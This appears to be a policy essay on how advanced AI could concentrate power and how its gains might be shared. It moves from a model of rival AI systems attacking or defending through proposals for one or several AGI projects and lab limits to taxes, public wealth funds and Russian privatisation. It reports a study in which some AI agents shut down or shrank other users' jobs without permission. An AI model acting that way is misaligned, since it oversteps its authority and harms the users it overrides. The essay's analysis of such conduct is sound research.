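To predict how many systems survive, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use four periods of time. Takeoff time runs from a system's creation until it is free to act and able to attack or defend itself. Lag time, LT, is how much later the second system starts. Attack time, AT, and defence time, DT, are how long each takes to prepare after takeoff. The leader can strike after takeoff time plus AT, and the follower is safe after LT plus takeoff time plus DT. Takeoff time appears on both sides and cancels out, so the leader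 wins if

AT < LT + DT

Suppose the follower is 60 days behind, an attack takes 6 days and a defence takes 3. The leader wins easily, because it needs only 6 days and the follower needs 63. If the lag is 15 days and an attack takes 30, the follower is ready after 18 days and survives. Slowing everyone down can also help the follower. With an attack time of 100 days, a defence time of 50 and a lag of 51, the leader wins by one day. If scarce resources make attack and defence both take 50% longer while the lag stays the same, the leader needs 150 days and the follower only 126.

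The simple model assumes that there are two systems, that both know which is ahead, and that the leader always attacks. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein then let the leader choose. If it values victory at V, a failed attack at F and peace at N, and its chance of victory is p, it attacks if

p × V + (1 − p) × F > N

With V at 100, N at 60 and F at 0, a system attacks only if its chance of winning is above 60 per cent. A 90 per cent chance against one rival is enough. If it faces five rivals and has an independent 90 per cent chance of defeating each, its chance of defeating all five is 59 per cent, so it does not attack. A system that isn't sure it is ahead has another reason to defend itself first, because a stronger system may be preparing to attack it.

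We learn less from this about people who own obedient AI. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not use them to disarm the Soviet Union. The United States had few bombs, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of Europe in response. In the model's terms, today's nuclear states have already completed one kind of defence, unless AI finds a way to disarm them.

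People can also bargain, whereas Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume that the AI systems in their model cannot, because the leader could always break an agreement later. They therefore recommend that each system know less about its rivals' strength, so that attackers are less confident. That could backfire between human governments, since wars often begin when two sides disagree about who would win. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also doubt that their model fits a conflict between AI and humanity, which would look more like a conventional war.

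Applied to human rulers, the thought experiment depends on how good the candidates are. Suppose a fraction a of possible rulers would treat outsiders well, that a friendly minority can always protect them, and that rivalry ends in a ruinous war with probability c. Several rulers are then safer if

1 − c > a

If one candidate in ten is decent, rivalry is safer unless a ruinous war is more than 90 per cent likely. If a trustworthy selection procedure raised the chance of getting a decent ruler to eight in ten, a single ruler would be safer once the risk of war passed 20 per cent. The case for a single centre therefore depends on choosing a decent ruler and keeping that ruler decent once no outside pressure remains.

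### One Western project or several

Merging Western AI companies into one project would be a smaller step towards a single centre of power. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares such a project with several, and finds two factors that fairly clearly favour one option or the other and two that do not.

Combining Western AI companies into one project would probably reduce racing between them. The benefit may be modest, since teams inside the project can still compete and regulators could slow several companies without merging them. Competition can also improve safety, because it gives companies reasons to inspect one another's systems and to sell products that customers trust.

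The effect of pooling all Western chips in one government project on the race with China is unclear. It might give the United States a longer lead, which the country could use to slow down at the most dangerous stage. But China might respond by pooling its own chips, and a large government project would bring more bureaucracy and less innovation. A project created to beat China might also be politically hard to stop.

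A single project would concentrate power further. Fewer outsiders would have both the skill and the motive to expose misconduct, and the rest of the world would have worse access to advanced AI. The project would also work more closely with the government, because there is only one president to deal with. Lawmakers could require it to sell access and submit to outside checks, but Forethought considers these measures weaker than competition, because the project might ignore a policy without consequence, whereas a company loses business if it ignores its competitors.

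It is also unclear whether a single project would keep secrets safer. It would have fewer systems to guard and could use the government's best security, but it would be a more valuable target, and spies might start attacking it earlier.

Forethought concludes that centralising is "probably net bad" because it concentrates power, but stresses how uncertain this is. It thinks the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects. Its judgement rests partly on its estimate that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI is below 10 per cent, which is lower than many researchers' estimates. Someone who put that risk at 50 per cent might accept a greater danger of dictatorship if a merger really reduced racing.

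Events since then support both sides. OpenAI paused despite having competitors, and Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for new advanced models by six weeks, so restraint is possible under competition. But the US government has shown that it can hold back releases from separate companies. If it can command them all, keeping them separate protects the public less than Forethought hoped.

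### Separate agents with a shared budget

Defenders of a single centre also expect it to waste less. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, tested a small version of this claim with AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user. They ran five models through 77 scenarios in which several users needed something that could not satisfy them all. In one arrangement a single coordinator served every user. In another, each user had a separate agent, and the agents could send one another messages. The results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 were typical:

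| What the users shared | Measure | One coordinator | Separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computing budget for 4 to 16 researchers | Share of the best possible value | 64% | 30% |
| A queue for adding code before a deadline | Share of the best possible value | 92% | 81% |
| A full clinic calendar | Urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% |

In a fourth setting, group orders and bookings, the coordinator met one user's particular request about twice as often as the separate agents did. The agents sharing a computing budget reached only 7 per cent of the possible value when they exchanged no messages.

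Larger groups often failed because most agents did nothing. When the number of agents sharing the budget rose from 4 to 16, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 per cent. In the group orders, agents often completed a purchase before reading a message another agent had already sent.

Shared rules closed much of the gap. In the clinic, the separate agents' success rate rose from 71 to 95 per cent when they were told to book urgent patients the same day and to act on information from any caller. The coordinator's rate was 84 per cent. Paliskara and colleagues also reran group orders that had failed. Claude Opus 5 honoured the request in 73 per cent of these orders when checkout was blocked until the buying agent had read its messages, compared with 46 per cent without the block.

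The experiment did not test capture, because the coordinator had no interests of its own and could not keep any of the budget. It also received every request directly, whereas a world government would have to learn what billions of people need from officials who may mislead it. The tasks were simulations, and AI judges decided whether agents had consent to interfere with one another. Nobody compared the judges' verdicts with human ones. Some agents shut down or shrank other users' jobs without permission, and those runs usually had higher total scores. Higher output can therefore come from overriding some users, and citizens would face the same risk under an efficient central power.

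Separate agents are also less diverse than they seem if they run on the same model. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave 50 GPT agents a routing tip and a choice of two roads. When the researchers added a sentence warning that others might follow the tip, the agents crowded onto one road and left the other nearly empty. Their average journey rose from 64 to 95 minutes, although any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching. Ten ministries that take advice from one model may all make the same mistake, so they offer little of the protection that Duettmann expects from several centres.

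### When weapons favour attackers

Rivalry is much more dangerous if a small group could use a weapon to do enormous harm before anyone could stop it. Suppose each holder of such a weapon has a 0.1 per cent chance of using it in any year. Over fifty years, the chance of at least one use is 5 per cent with one holder and 39 per cent with ten. With a thousand holders, it is 63 per cent in the first year.

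This is a strong argument for keeping such weapons in few hands, but a single holder may also be more willing to use them, because nobody could retaliate. If a single holder had a 1 per cent chance of using them each year, the danger over fifty years would be about the same as with ten holders who deterred one another and each had a 0.1 per cent chance.

Whether attackers have the advantage depends on the weapon and on how much defenders spend. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's hacking example, a program has 100 flaws. If the attacker and defender each find one at random, there is only a 1% chance that the defender has fixed the one the attacker found. A defender who can afford to find and fix all 100 is safe. AI that searches for flaws could therefore help defenders in the end, after a dangerous period in which attackers need only one unfixed flaw. Defence looks harder against biological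 weapons, since an attacker can prepare several diseases in secret and each may need its own vaccine. Air filters and masks work against unidentified diseases, but only where people already have them.

Even then, the world may need a monopoly only on the weapon. The United States and the Soviet Union backed a treaty in 1968 to limit the spread of nuclear weapons while remaining bitter rivals. The treaty did not stop North Korea, whose weapons protect its government from foreign attack but give its people no protection from that government. Cheap weapons of this kind could similarly let a state refuse to join a worldwide tax, without giving its citizens any leverage over the people who avoided the tax as a result.

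### Arrangements in between

Forethought suggests limiting a central project to the first stage of training and to safety tests. The project would have to share models nearly as good as its best with private companies, which would adapt them and sell access. Although these companies would still compete, the project would hold the strongest model. It could have many overseers, but Forethought has seen no convincing explanation of what would stop it from ignoring them once it was powerful enough.

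Alternatively, several projects could work under common rules. One proposal would require a public body to approve the training of any model much more capable than existing ones. Another would make the leader sell its competitors any model trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best. In the polarity model, this rule shortens the lag, so the leader has less time to attack an unprepared rival. It would also reduce the reward for leading, and perhaps investment in research.

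The labs could also agree on limits themselves. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. A lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could rise as safety methods improved. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* adds that OpenAI still wants "a competitive AI ecosystem in which many companies can succeed", partly to keep power from concentrating. Shared limits would fit that aim, since other labs could catch up while the leader waited.

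Such a deal holds only if cheating doesn't pay. If a lab gains G by secretly passing a limit, inspectors catch it with probability d and the penalty is P, it keeps the agreement when

d × P > G

If cheating gained a lab €10 billion and the penalty were €20 billion, inspectors would have to catch more than half of all cheats to deter cheating. OpenAI's proposal leaves enforcement and the role of governments open, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The measure OpenAI suggests is perplexity, which records how well a model predicts text. Pachocki concedes that labs' figures are hard to compare and that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't check OpenAI's published figures either, because they come from the company's internal code. Regular meetings to agree on limits would also give the labs a chance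 to agree on prices or on resisting taxes.

In the Paris Call of 9 November, developers promised to admit qualified outside testers and to build ways of shutting their models down, while governments promised secure channels for whistleblowers and clearer liability for large-scale harm, including harm across borders (ABC Color, *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas*, 2026). Six countries and ten companies signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports the French safety group CeSIA's complaint that the declaration is too weak. The declaration sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk. Its shutdown mechanisms could help in an accident, but whoever controls one could also use it to cut off a customer or a country.

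For someone who depends on a monthly payment, several projects under enforced rules look like the best of these arrangements. They preserve possible rivals, and the clinic experiment suggests that rules can remove much of the waste. But the enforcer must be strong enough to punish a leading lab without being able to command all of the labs. The table compares each arrangement with a baseline of several rivals under no common rules. Its entries are judgements, since nobody has tried most of these arrangements with advanced AI.

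| Danger | One centre for the world | One Western project, many overseers | Several projects, enforced rules | Voluntary agreement between labs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labs cut safety work to stay ahead | Lowers | Lowers in the West, unclear with China | Lowers | Lowers slightly |
| War between great powers | Raises during the transition, lowers afterwards | Unclear | Lowers if the powers join | Little change |
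| Small groups get catastrophic weapons | Lowers | Lowers somewhat | Lowers if the rules cover access | Lowers slightly |
| A leader seizes lasting control | Raises greatly | Raises | Lowers if the enforcer is independent | Little change |
| Nobody corrects a serious mistake | Raises greatly | Raises | Lowers somewhat | Little change |
| Owners move capital to escape tax | Lowers if the centre wants to tax them | Little change | Little change without a tax treaty | Little change |
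| Companies collude against the public | Removes the rivals but leaves a monopoly | Raises | Lowers if the rules forbid it | Raises slightly |
| Citizens have nowhere to leave for | Raises greatly | Little change | Little change | Little change |

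## Raising the money when capital can move

Short of a world authority, no arrangement does much to stop owners from moving capital to escape tax. A country that wants to share AI's gains needs to tax something that cannot easily leave and will still be valuable once machines do most of the work. Wages will not work as that tax base. Anthropic (2026) points out in its Economic Policy Framework that the United States taxes labour at much higher rates than capital. If income shifted from workers to owners, tax revenue would shrink as a share of the economy just as more people needed government support.

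### Which taxes would still raise money

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) compares the main proposals in a single model. In the model, output requires both hardware, such as chips and robots, and thinking, which people or AI software can supply. Because a company can copy software onto every machine it owns, hardware becomes the scarce input once software can do all the thinking. Hardware then earns nearly all the income, and the shares going to human work and to software approach zero.

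The table combines these results with Trammell and Patel's points about land and inheritance.

| Source of revenue | While some work still needs people | Once machines can do everything | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income from capital, including chips and robots | Works | Works, since nearly all income is of this kind | Owners can invest abroad instead |
| Use of AI software | Helps at first, then fades | Raises almost nothing | Software becomes abundant |
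| Consumption | Works | Works only if people consume much of what is made | Owners can reinvest and wait |
| Land and energy | Raises a little | Raises a little until they run short | They earn a small share of income |
| Inheritance | Works slowly | Works slowly | It collects once a generation |
| Publicly owned shares | Works | Works | The government gains a hand in the companies |

A tax on software raises little if software's share of national income becomes small. One such tax is a "token tax" on the use of AI models, measured in tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. Suppose software earns 20 per cent of national income and hardware earns 30 per cent. A 30 per cent tax on software income then raises 6 per cent of national income, the same as a 20 per cent tax on hardware income. If software's share later falls to 1 per cent and hardware's rises to 95 per cent, the software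 tax raises 0.3 per cent of national income and the hardware tax raises 19 per cent.

This depends on software staying abundant. A dominant developer could keep its share of income high by charging a high price, and Growiec and colleagues deliberately leave monopoly out. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) includes it and finds that early in the transition a monopolist's profits grow more slowly than the losses of the workers it displaces, so a tax on those profits cannot compensate those workers. The government would also have to tax people whose pay AI raises, such as the engineers who build it. Later the profits overtake the losses and the tax alone is enough. A payment funded only by AI profits could therefore fall short in its first years, when leakage would also do the most harm.

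According to Growiec and colleagues, the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood favour consumption taxes during the transition. If the rate stays the same over time, the tax gives owners of capital no reason to save less. Poor people spend a larger share of their income than rich people do, so the tax alone takes a larger share of their income, but an equal payment to everyone can more than offset this. With average spending of €50,000, a 20 per cent tax would fund a payment of €10,000 to each person, while someone who spent €10,000 would pay €2,000 in tax.

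Korinek and Lockwood expect a consumption tax to fail if AI systems use much of the economy's output for purposes other than human consumption. The tax could also fail if AI is obedient but its owners put nearly everything into more machines. A 20 per cent tax raises 12 per cent of output when people consume 60 per cent of it, but only 1 per cent when they consume 5 per cent. Trammell and Patel add that owners who expect the rate to fall can postpone their spending until it does. Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) describes Korinek and Lockwood's suggestion to tax tokens sold to people first, then computing hardware once AI systems are large consumers.

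Land cannot move abroad, and meters already measure electricity. But a land tax higher than the rent would make the land worthless to own, and natural resources earn at most about 5 per cent of income. Trammell and Patel expect that share to rise a great deal only after robot factories and solar panels have covered much of the world.

They are more hopeful about taxing large inheritances. About half of what people leave to their heirs is money they would have spent had they lived longer, so taxing it discourages saving less than other taxes on capital do. But an inheritance tax collects money slowly. If a fortune changes hands every 30 years, a 40 per cent inheritance tax takes about as much as an annual wealth tax of 1.7 per cent, which hardly slows a fortune that doubles every year. Family trusts or much longer lives could delay the tax further.

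Governments could also charge companies before they build robots or chips. In *Plan A*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project that Growiec and colleagues discuss, countries cap the production of both, auction permits and pay the revenue to citizens. A company has to buy the permit first, so it gains less by hiding profits afterwards. The cap works only if every important country joins.

### Why capital leaves faster when growth is fast

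To move capital abroad, owners can usually let a factory wear out and build the next one in another country. Trammell and Patel show how much faster this works when returns are high. Suppose an investor has €100 million of machines in each of two countries. One country raises its tax, and from then on the investor reinvests the income from both in the other. At a return of 5 per cent a year, the low-tax country has twice as many machines as the high-tax one after a little over eight years. At 100 per cent, it has three times as many after one year.

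Owners can withdraw capital from a country faster when it wears out faster, because they can stop replacing it. If AI hardware loses 30 per cent of its value a year, the rate Albrecht thinks plausible, an owner who stops replacing it would halve his holdings there in about two years. Companies today also hesitate to leave because they need skilled workers, but robot factories could go almost anywhere, perhaps even into international waters or space.

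Competition between governments then lowers the tax. Suppose two states each hold half of the world's machines, and each percentage point of difference between their tax rates drives m per cent of all machines to the cheaper one. A state that charges t while its rival charges t′ collects

t × [1/2 + m × (t′ − t)]

If each state chooses the rate that raises the most revenue given the other's, both end up charging

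t = 1/(2m)

When m is 1, both charge 50 per cent. If machines become five times as mobile, both charge 10 per cent, and each collects 5 per cent of all machine income. If they agreed to go back to 50 per cent, each would collect 25 per cent of that income. But if one then cut its rate to 40 per cent while the other stayed at 50, it would attract every machine and collect 40 per cent of all machine income.

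Larger countries can punish a tax haven by refusing to trade with it, and they lose little as long as its small population limits its economy. Trammell and Patel warn that under full automation, the country that attracts the most capital might outgrow all the others combined and threaten any country that tried to sanction it. They see some hope in AI that detects cheating quickly and makes threats of punishment believable, but call the hope "tenuous".

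A single authority would have no rival to undercut its tax rate, but it could keep the money. If the two competing states tax machine income at 10 per cent and pass on 80 per cent of the revenue, citizens receive 8 per cent of that income. An authority that taxes at 50 per cent has to pass on 16 per cent of its revenue to match that. Ugandan district offices passed on 13 per cent of school grants in the early 1990s, which would not be enough.

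Even a tax that nobody can escape slows growth when growth comes from building machines. Suppose machines return 30 per cent a year, owners reinvest everything left after tax, and recipients spend everything they get. A 50 per cent tax on machine income lowers growth to 15 per cent a year, and a 10 per cent tax lowers it to 27 per cent. Citizens receive five times as much under the higher tax at first, but after about 16 years the lower tax pays them more each year. They might still prefer the higher tax, because those 16 years include when they lose their wages, and because later payments depend on a promise that someone may break.

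### The proposals of 2026

American companies and politicians spent much of 2026 proposing ways to share AI's gains. In April, OpenAI released a 13-page document that, The Next Web reports, called for taxes on automated labour and a nationally managed public wealth fund, which AI companies would partly finance. OpenAI's page for the document, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), describes the ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory". By July its chief executive, Sam Altman, was suggesting that leading AI companies each give 5 per cent of their shares to the public, according to Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026).

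Anthropic's proposals depend on the unemployment rate. If the rate is around 5 per cent, the company would give more people the savings accounts that the federal government has begun to open for newborns, and let those accounts hold shares in AI companies. If unemployment rises above any historical peak, it lists possible revenue sources, including taxes on capital gains, consumption, tokens and computing power, but says it is not ready to advocate any of them. Its chief executive, Amodei, is slightly more definite, writing in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax could fund a basic income.

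In January, Amodei told billionaires that if they opposed a good tax, they would get "a bad version designed by a mob", as Fortune reported. His warning follows Acemoglu and Robinson's theory of concessions, and it can persuade billionaires only while they have reason to fear a mob.

The boldest plan is the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in June. It would impose a one-time 50 per cent tax, payable in shares, on companies with at least $200 million a year in AI-related revenue. The shares would go into a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned fund that holds assets and spends or pays out the returns. Companies that later passed the threshold would also pay the tax, and companies with other businesses would have to separate those from their AI business.

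Ownership has an advantage over a profit tax because a state with half of a company's shares receives half of whatever the company pays its shareholders, wherever it earned the money. The bill would also apply the tax to companies that moved abroad but kept their American managers or most of their shareholders. Critics quoted by The Center Square still expect AI companies to go offshore. Their objection is more convincing for companies that do not exist yet, because a founder who expects to lose half the shares once revenue reaches $200 million can start the company in another country.

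President Trump's position is vaguer. Prospect quotes him promising a meeting with AI executives about "giving back something to the public" and predicting that "the public will become very rich". The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake* reports that the talks had lasted more than a year without settling any terms.

Congress had not passed Sanders's bill by early December 2026, and the talks do not appear to have led to an agreement for OpenAI to hand over shares. Roll Call (2026) called the bill unlikely to become law under a Republican Congress. The bill lapses when the new Congress meets in January, so Sanders would have to introduce it again. The Democrats' midterm victory improves its chances, but Trump could veto it, and he has not committed to a 50 per cent stake.

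### What $7 trillion would pay

Sanders estimates that the fund would start with $7 trillion, or about $20,600 for each of 340 million Americans. A 4 per cent payout would give each person about $820 a year, and the 5 per cent payout in the bill would give about $1,030. The bill also lets the government spend the payout on health care, education and housing, so people's cheques could be smaller.

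Altman's 5 per cent of the same companies would be a tenth as large and would pay each person about $82 a year at a 4 per cent payout. If only OpenAI took part, at its valuation of about $850 billion, each person would get $5 a year.

American workers earned almost $12 trillion in 2024, according to Prospect. The fund's first payout of $350 billion would replace about 3 per cent of that. If AI eliminated half of all wages, the loss would be 17 times the payout. The fund could grow along with the companies, and at ten times its initial value it would pay each person more than $10,000 a year. It offers some insurance against large wage losses, because AI that caused them would probably also have made these companies far more valuable.

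Finding cash could be difficult in the early years. The Decoder notes that OpenAI and Anthropic were still spending much more than they earned, and such companies seldom pay dividends. If the fund had to sell 5 per cent of its shares each year to make the payments, the public's stake would fall from 50 to 25 per cent in less than 14 years. Recipients would also lose if share prices fell, since halving the fund's value would halve the payment, although Sanders's office writes that companies, not the government, would bear the losses.

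### Who would vote the public's shares

Voting shares would give the public some control over AI companies, and Sanders considers that control as important as the money. In an opinion article, he proposed that the federal government hold voting shares and half the seats on each company's board, so that it could block decisions that hurt citizens. Under the bill, a seven-member commission would vote the shares. The president would nominate its members from a list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them.

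No more than four of the seven commissioners could belong to one party, but four is a majority. Half of a company's votes is enough to block any proposal, and to pass one with the support of a single other shareholder. Four commissioners loyal to a president could therefore have great influence over every large American AI company at once. They might use it to protect workers or stop a dangerous release, but they might also use it to have models trained to favour the president. Competition between the companies would offer little protection against this, since they would all have the same largest shareholder.

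The commission might even want less competition, because a shareholder that owns half of every competing company gains when the companies raise prices together. The bill directs commissioners to promote both fair competition and the fund's financial solvency, but a joint price rise would help solvency at the expense of competition.

A smaller stake gives the government less control, but it can still weaken regulation. Suppose a safety rule would lower the combined value of these companies, $14 trillion by Sanders's estimate, by a tenth. A government with half the shares would lose $700 billion, and one with 5 per cent would lose $70 billion. Prospect suggests that Altman may see giving up 5 per cent as a small price for protection against regulation. It points to Norway, which has made progress on sustainability but still issues new oil and gas licences in the Arctic. The Decoder warns that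 a government might also rescue a failing company to protect its investment. The bill forbids using the fund's money for bailouts, but Congress could still approve other money for them.

Government would still influence the market without a formal system of public ownership. *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (Wilkins and Tucker, 2026) describes how the Trump administration demanded 10 per cent of the chipmaker Intel while replacing a grant, then announced deals for shares in more than two dozen companies, with little or no public debate. Wilkins and Tucker support public stakes as a way for citizens to influence how a few companies change work and public discussion. A fund set up by law, with published votes, would at least be easier to monitor than a series of private deals. Non-voting shares would reduce the danger of political control but leave the founders'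 power intact.

### People outside the country

OpenAI's fund would pay "every citizen", and Sanders's would pay Americans. A clinic in Nairobi that subscribed to an American model would help finance the American payment but receive none of it. Dividing the first payout of Sanders's fund among everyone in the world would give each person about $42 a year. Anthropic says the principles of its framework are meant to be global, but its proposals are for the United States. It adds that only 52 per cent of the world's population has any social protection, so many governments would struggle to deliver a payment even if someone else provided the money.

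Income inequality could be a misleading measure of how well people are doing in a country that imports its AI. Growiec and colleagues show that when foreigners own more of the machines, the country's residents can become more equal and poorer at the same time, because the richest owners live elsewhere.

Such a country can tax AI companies where their customers are. Under rules proposed by the tax expert David Gamage, a government would treat a multinational and its subsidiaries as one company and tax a share of its profits equal to the country's share of its sales. If the five owners in the hypothetical country of ten million moved their headquarters to an island but still made 40 per cent of their sales at home, the treasury could tax 40 per cent of their worldwide profits. The neighbour without an AI company could tax its own share in the same way. This works only while residents have money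 to spend, and a seller could threaten to withdraw from a small market.

Countries can also buy shares. According to BetaKit's *Cohere deal won't be last time feds take stake*, Canada agreed in October 2026 to invest up to C$1.6 billion in the AI developer Cohere, and its AI minister said this would give Canadians "a seat at the table". That is roughly C$40 per Canadian, in a company that competes with much larger American ones. Buying American shares would spread the risk better, but it would give Canada little say and leave its money within reach of the American government. Countries too poor to buy shares would gain little from either option.

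### Signs that a revenue plan is failing

Total revenue can rise for years after a plan to tax capital has begun to fail, because the economy is growing. Comparing revenue with income from capital is more useful. If profits double while the tax on them raises only 20 per cent more, owners have found a way to avoid it. New investment gives an earlier warning than the existing stock of machines, since owners keep paying tax on old data centres while building the replacements abroad. A company that makes 40 per cent of its sales in a country but reports only 5 per cent of its profits there is probably shifting profits elsewhere.

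Growth can also shrink the payment's share of output without anyone voting for a cut. If a payment equal to 10 per cent of output stayed fixed in euros while output grew by 30 per cent a year, it would equal only 0.7 per cent of output after ten years. Growiec and colleagues expect owners to lobby against any rule that makes the payment rise with income from capital. A plan that depends on taxing tokens has the same problem if receipts stop growing while spending on chips and robots continues to rise.

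If the government holds a public stake in AI companies, warning signs of capture would include selling shares to cover ordinary payments, exempting companies it partly owns from safety rules, and keeping its votes secret. The clearest sign would be a company changing what its models tell people about the president shortly after the president's appointees voted on its board.

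## Choosing between cash, services, a public fund and shares

A government that has taken money or shares from AI companies has to decide in what form citizens will receive them. Epoch AI orders the options by how much control they give people over the machines that earn the income. Philanthropy gives them none, and a basic income gives them a little, through their vote. With a sovereign wealth fund, the state also votes as a shareholder. With universal basic capital, citizens themselves own income-earning assets, such as company shares. Citizens have the most control when they own machines that they can switch off.

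The table applies this ordering to the hypothetical country of ten million and adds free services and allotments of computing power.

| What citizens get | Who could stop it | Who would lose property | What people can do with it besides spend it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gifts from the owners | Each donor | Nobody | Save it |
| Free services | Parliament or the ministry that runs them | Nobody | Use them, but not save or sell them |
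| Universal basic income | Parliament or whoever runs the payment system | Nobody | Save it, buy shares, fund a campaign |
| Computing power | Whoever runs the data centres | Nobody, unless citizens own the chips | Run an AI of their choice, or pool it with others |
| Sovereign wealth fund | A government that controls the fund | One owner, the state | Elect politicians who direct the fund |
| Universal basic capital | Parliament, the share registry or company directors | Ten million owners | Vote at company meetings, sue directors |
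| Capital with off switches | Whoever can disable the switches | Ten million owners | Halt production |

Spreading shares among ten million owners gives less protection against capture than it seems to. If all the shares are in one electronic registry, a single law can cancel them in an afternoon. The owners would notice that, but they might not notice if the directors sold the company's best data centre below its value to a firm they owned themselves.

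Services have a similar weakness, because a government can let hospital queues grow for years without announcing anything, whereas a cut in a cash payment shows up in every recipient's bank account on the same day. But nobody can trick a patient into selling next year's operation for a little money today.

An allotment of computing power would be worth more to groups than to individuals. If the country had a million AI chips and reserved a tenth of their time for citizens, each person would get about 14 minutes a day on one chip. By pooling their time, 6,400 people could keep 64 chips running constantly, enough to run Kimi K3. A newspaper or a trade union could then check the government's claims with AI that neither the government nor the five owners had chosen. But the people who run the data centres could still cut off their access.

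Switches would let citizens do something like go on strike. If a million of the ten million shut down their machines, a tenth of the country's machine output would stop. The owners would respond by building machines without switches. If only today's machines had them and the stock grew by 30 per cent a year, citizens could switch off 7 per cent of it after ten years. Epoch AI itself warns that a badly designed way to shut down critical infrastructure would carry immense risks, and a hacker who gained control of the switches could do as much damage as the strikers.

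### Why not just give people money?

Epoch AI gives three reasons for a state to hand out capital, even though people could buy shares with a basic income. People may save too little or invest badly, a large fund can invest on better terms than a small saver, and widely spread ownership protects everyone from a few owners with armies of drones. It compares the last to the American founders' belief that widespread gun ownership would protect even people without guns.

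This protection is also why people might sell their shares too readily. Suppose a share will bring its owner payments worth €10,000, and a buyer who wants control of the country offers €11,000. If the buyer succeeds, every citizen will be €5,000 worse off. One person's sale barely affects whether he succeeds, so each citizen gains €1,000 by selling, but if all of them sell, each ends up €4,000 poorer.

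Growiec and colleagues therefore say that people must not be able to transfer or accumulate these holdings, or the scheme would stop reducing inequality. They see two advantages over a basic income. Income from shares grows with the capital behind them, without parliament having to raise it, and basic capital is the only policy they compare that changes who owns the machines. Their model assumes that shareholders receive what the capital earns. That assumption often failed in two countries that gave shares to most of their adults in the 1990s.

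### Russia's vouchers

Between October 1992 and January 1993, 150 million Russians could collect a voucher from a local savings bank for 25 roubles, then about 5 US cents. By the end of January, people had collected almost 97 per cent of the vouchers. Each had a face value of 10,000 roubles, and its owner could sell it, put it into an investment fund or bid with it for shares in a state company.

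Boycko, Shleifer and Vishny (1993), in *Privatizing Russia*, describe the programme as people who contributed ideas to it. Their main aim was to stop politicians from running companies, and they thought this required buying off everyone who could block the sale. Workers and managers therefore chose their own benefits before the public could bid:

| What insiders could take | Companies choosing it by July 1993 |
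|---|---|
| 25% free for workers, without votes, and 5% for top managers at a nominal price | 21% |
| 51% for workers and managers, with votes, at a price that inflation had made very low | 78% |
| Up to 40% for managers, very cheaply, if they promised to avoid bankruptcy | 1% |

The average auction then offered the public only about 22 per cent of a company. In one small survey, insiders ended up with about 70 per cent of their companies and outsiders with 14 per cent, while the state kept the rest. Managers often got their workers' votes as well, which gave them more control than their own shares did.

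The public's shares were also very cheap. Auction prices implied that all of Russian industry was worth $5 billion to $10 billion, about as much as one large American company. An equal share for each of 150 million people would have been worth $33 to $67. The truck maker ZIL, which had over 100,000 workers and a large area of land in Moscow, was valued at $16 million.

Russian manufacturers were worth about $100 per worker, compared with $100,000 in the United States. Because Russian wages and living standards were about a tenth of Western levels, Boycko and colleagues would have expected about $10,000. They attribute most of the gap to buyers' fears that workers would take profits as wages and benefits, managers would sell assets to their own firms, and the government would tax and interfere. Buyers apparently expected these three to take about 99 per cent of the value. Russia's vouchers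 were divided equally but gave a claim on only the remaining 1 per cent.

Low prices helped people who already had control. Managers bought more shares at auction and from their workers, sometimes with loans from the company. The managers of a Moscow hotel disguised its name at the auction, apparently to keep other bidders away, though the hotel still sold for a high price.

The designers of Russia's voucher privatisation considered placing shares in large mutual funds, as Poland planned to do. They decided against it because the funds would be hard to set up, managers would resist powerful shareholders, politicians might take the funds over, and people would probably like choosing for themselves. Private funds appeared anyway. *Voucher Privatization Funds in the Russian Federation* counts about 500 active ones, which collected 23.2 per cent of all vouchers but ended up with only about 6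 per cent of the privatised companies.

Russia's voucher funds had a relatively small effect on how insiders ran companies, according to *Investing in Insider-Dominated Firms*, a survey by Frydman, Pistor and Rapaczynski of 148 funds with shares in about 5,000 companies. A fund could not own more than 20 per cent of any company. The Moscow Times' *Voucher Funds Lost in Sell-Off Shuffle* describes funds stuck with nearly worthless shares and trading for quick profits to survive.

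### Loans for shares

The sales that made Russian privatisation notorious did not involve vouchers. In late 1995, the government was short of cash and faced an election that the Communists seemed likely to win. It borrowed about $800 million against stakes in 12 large companies. When it did not repay the loans, the lenders sold the stakes, usually to themselves. The auctions were a sham. At one, held in a remote Siberian town, the local airport closed that day, and the company's own pension fund won.

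Treisman (2010), in *"Loans for Shares" Revisited*, agrees that the auctions looked corrupt but thinks most of the other criticisms are wrong. The stakes made up only 8 to 10 per cent of the Russian stock market's value. The largest discounts went to managers from the Soviet era, not to the new tycoons known as oligarchs:

| Company | Who won the stake | Size of stake | Discount on the market price of October 1995 |
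|---|---|---|---|
| Norilsk Nickel | Vladimir Potanin | 38% | 13% |
| Sibneft (oil) | Boris Berezovsky | 51% | 16% |
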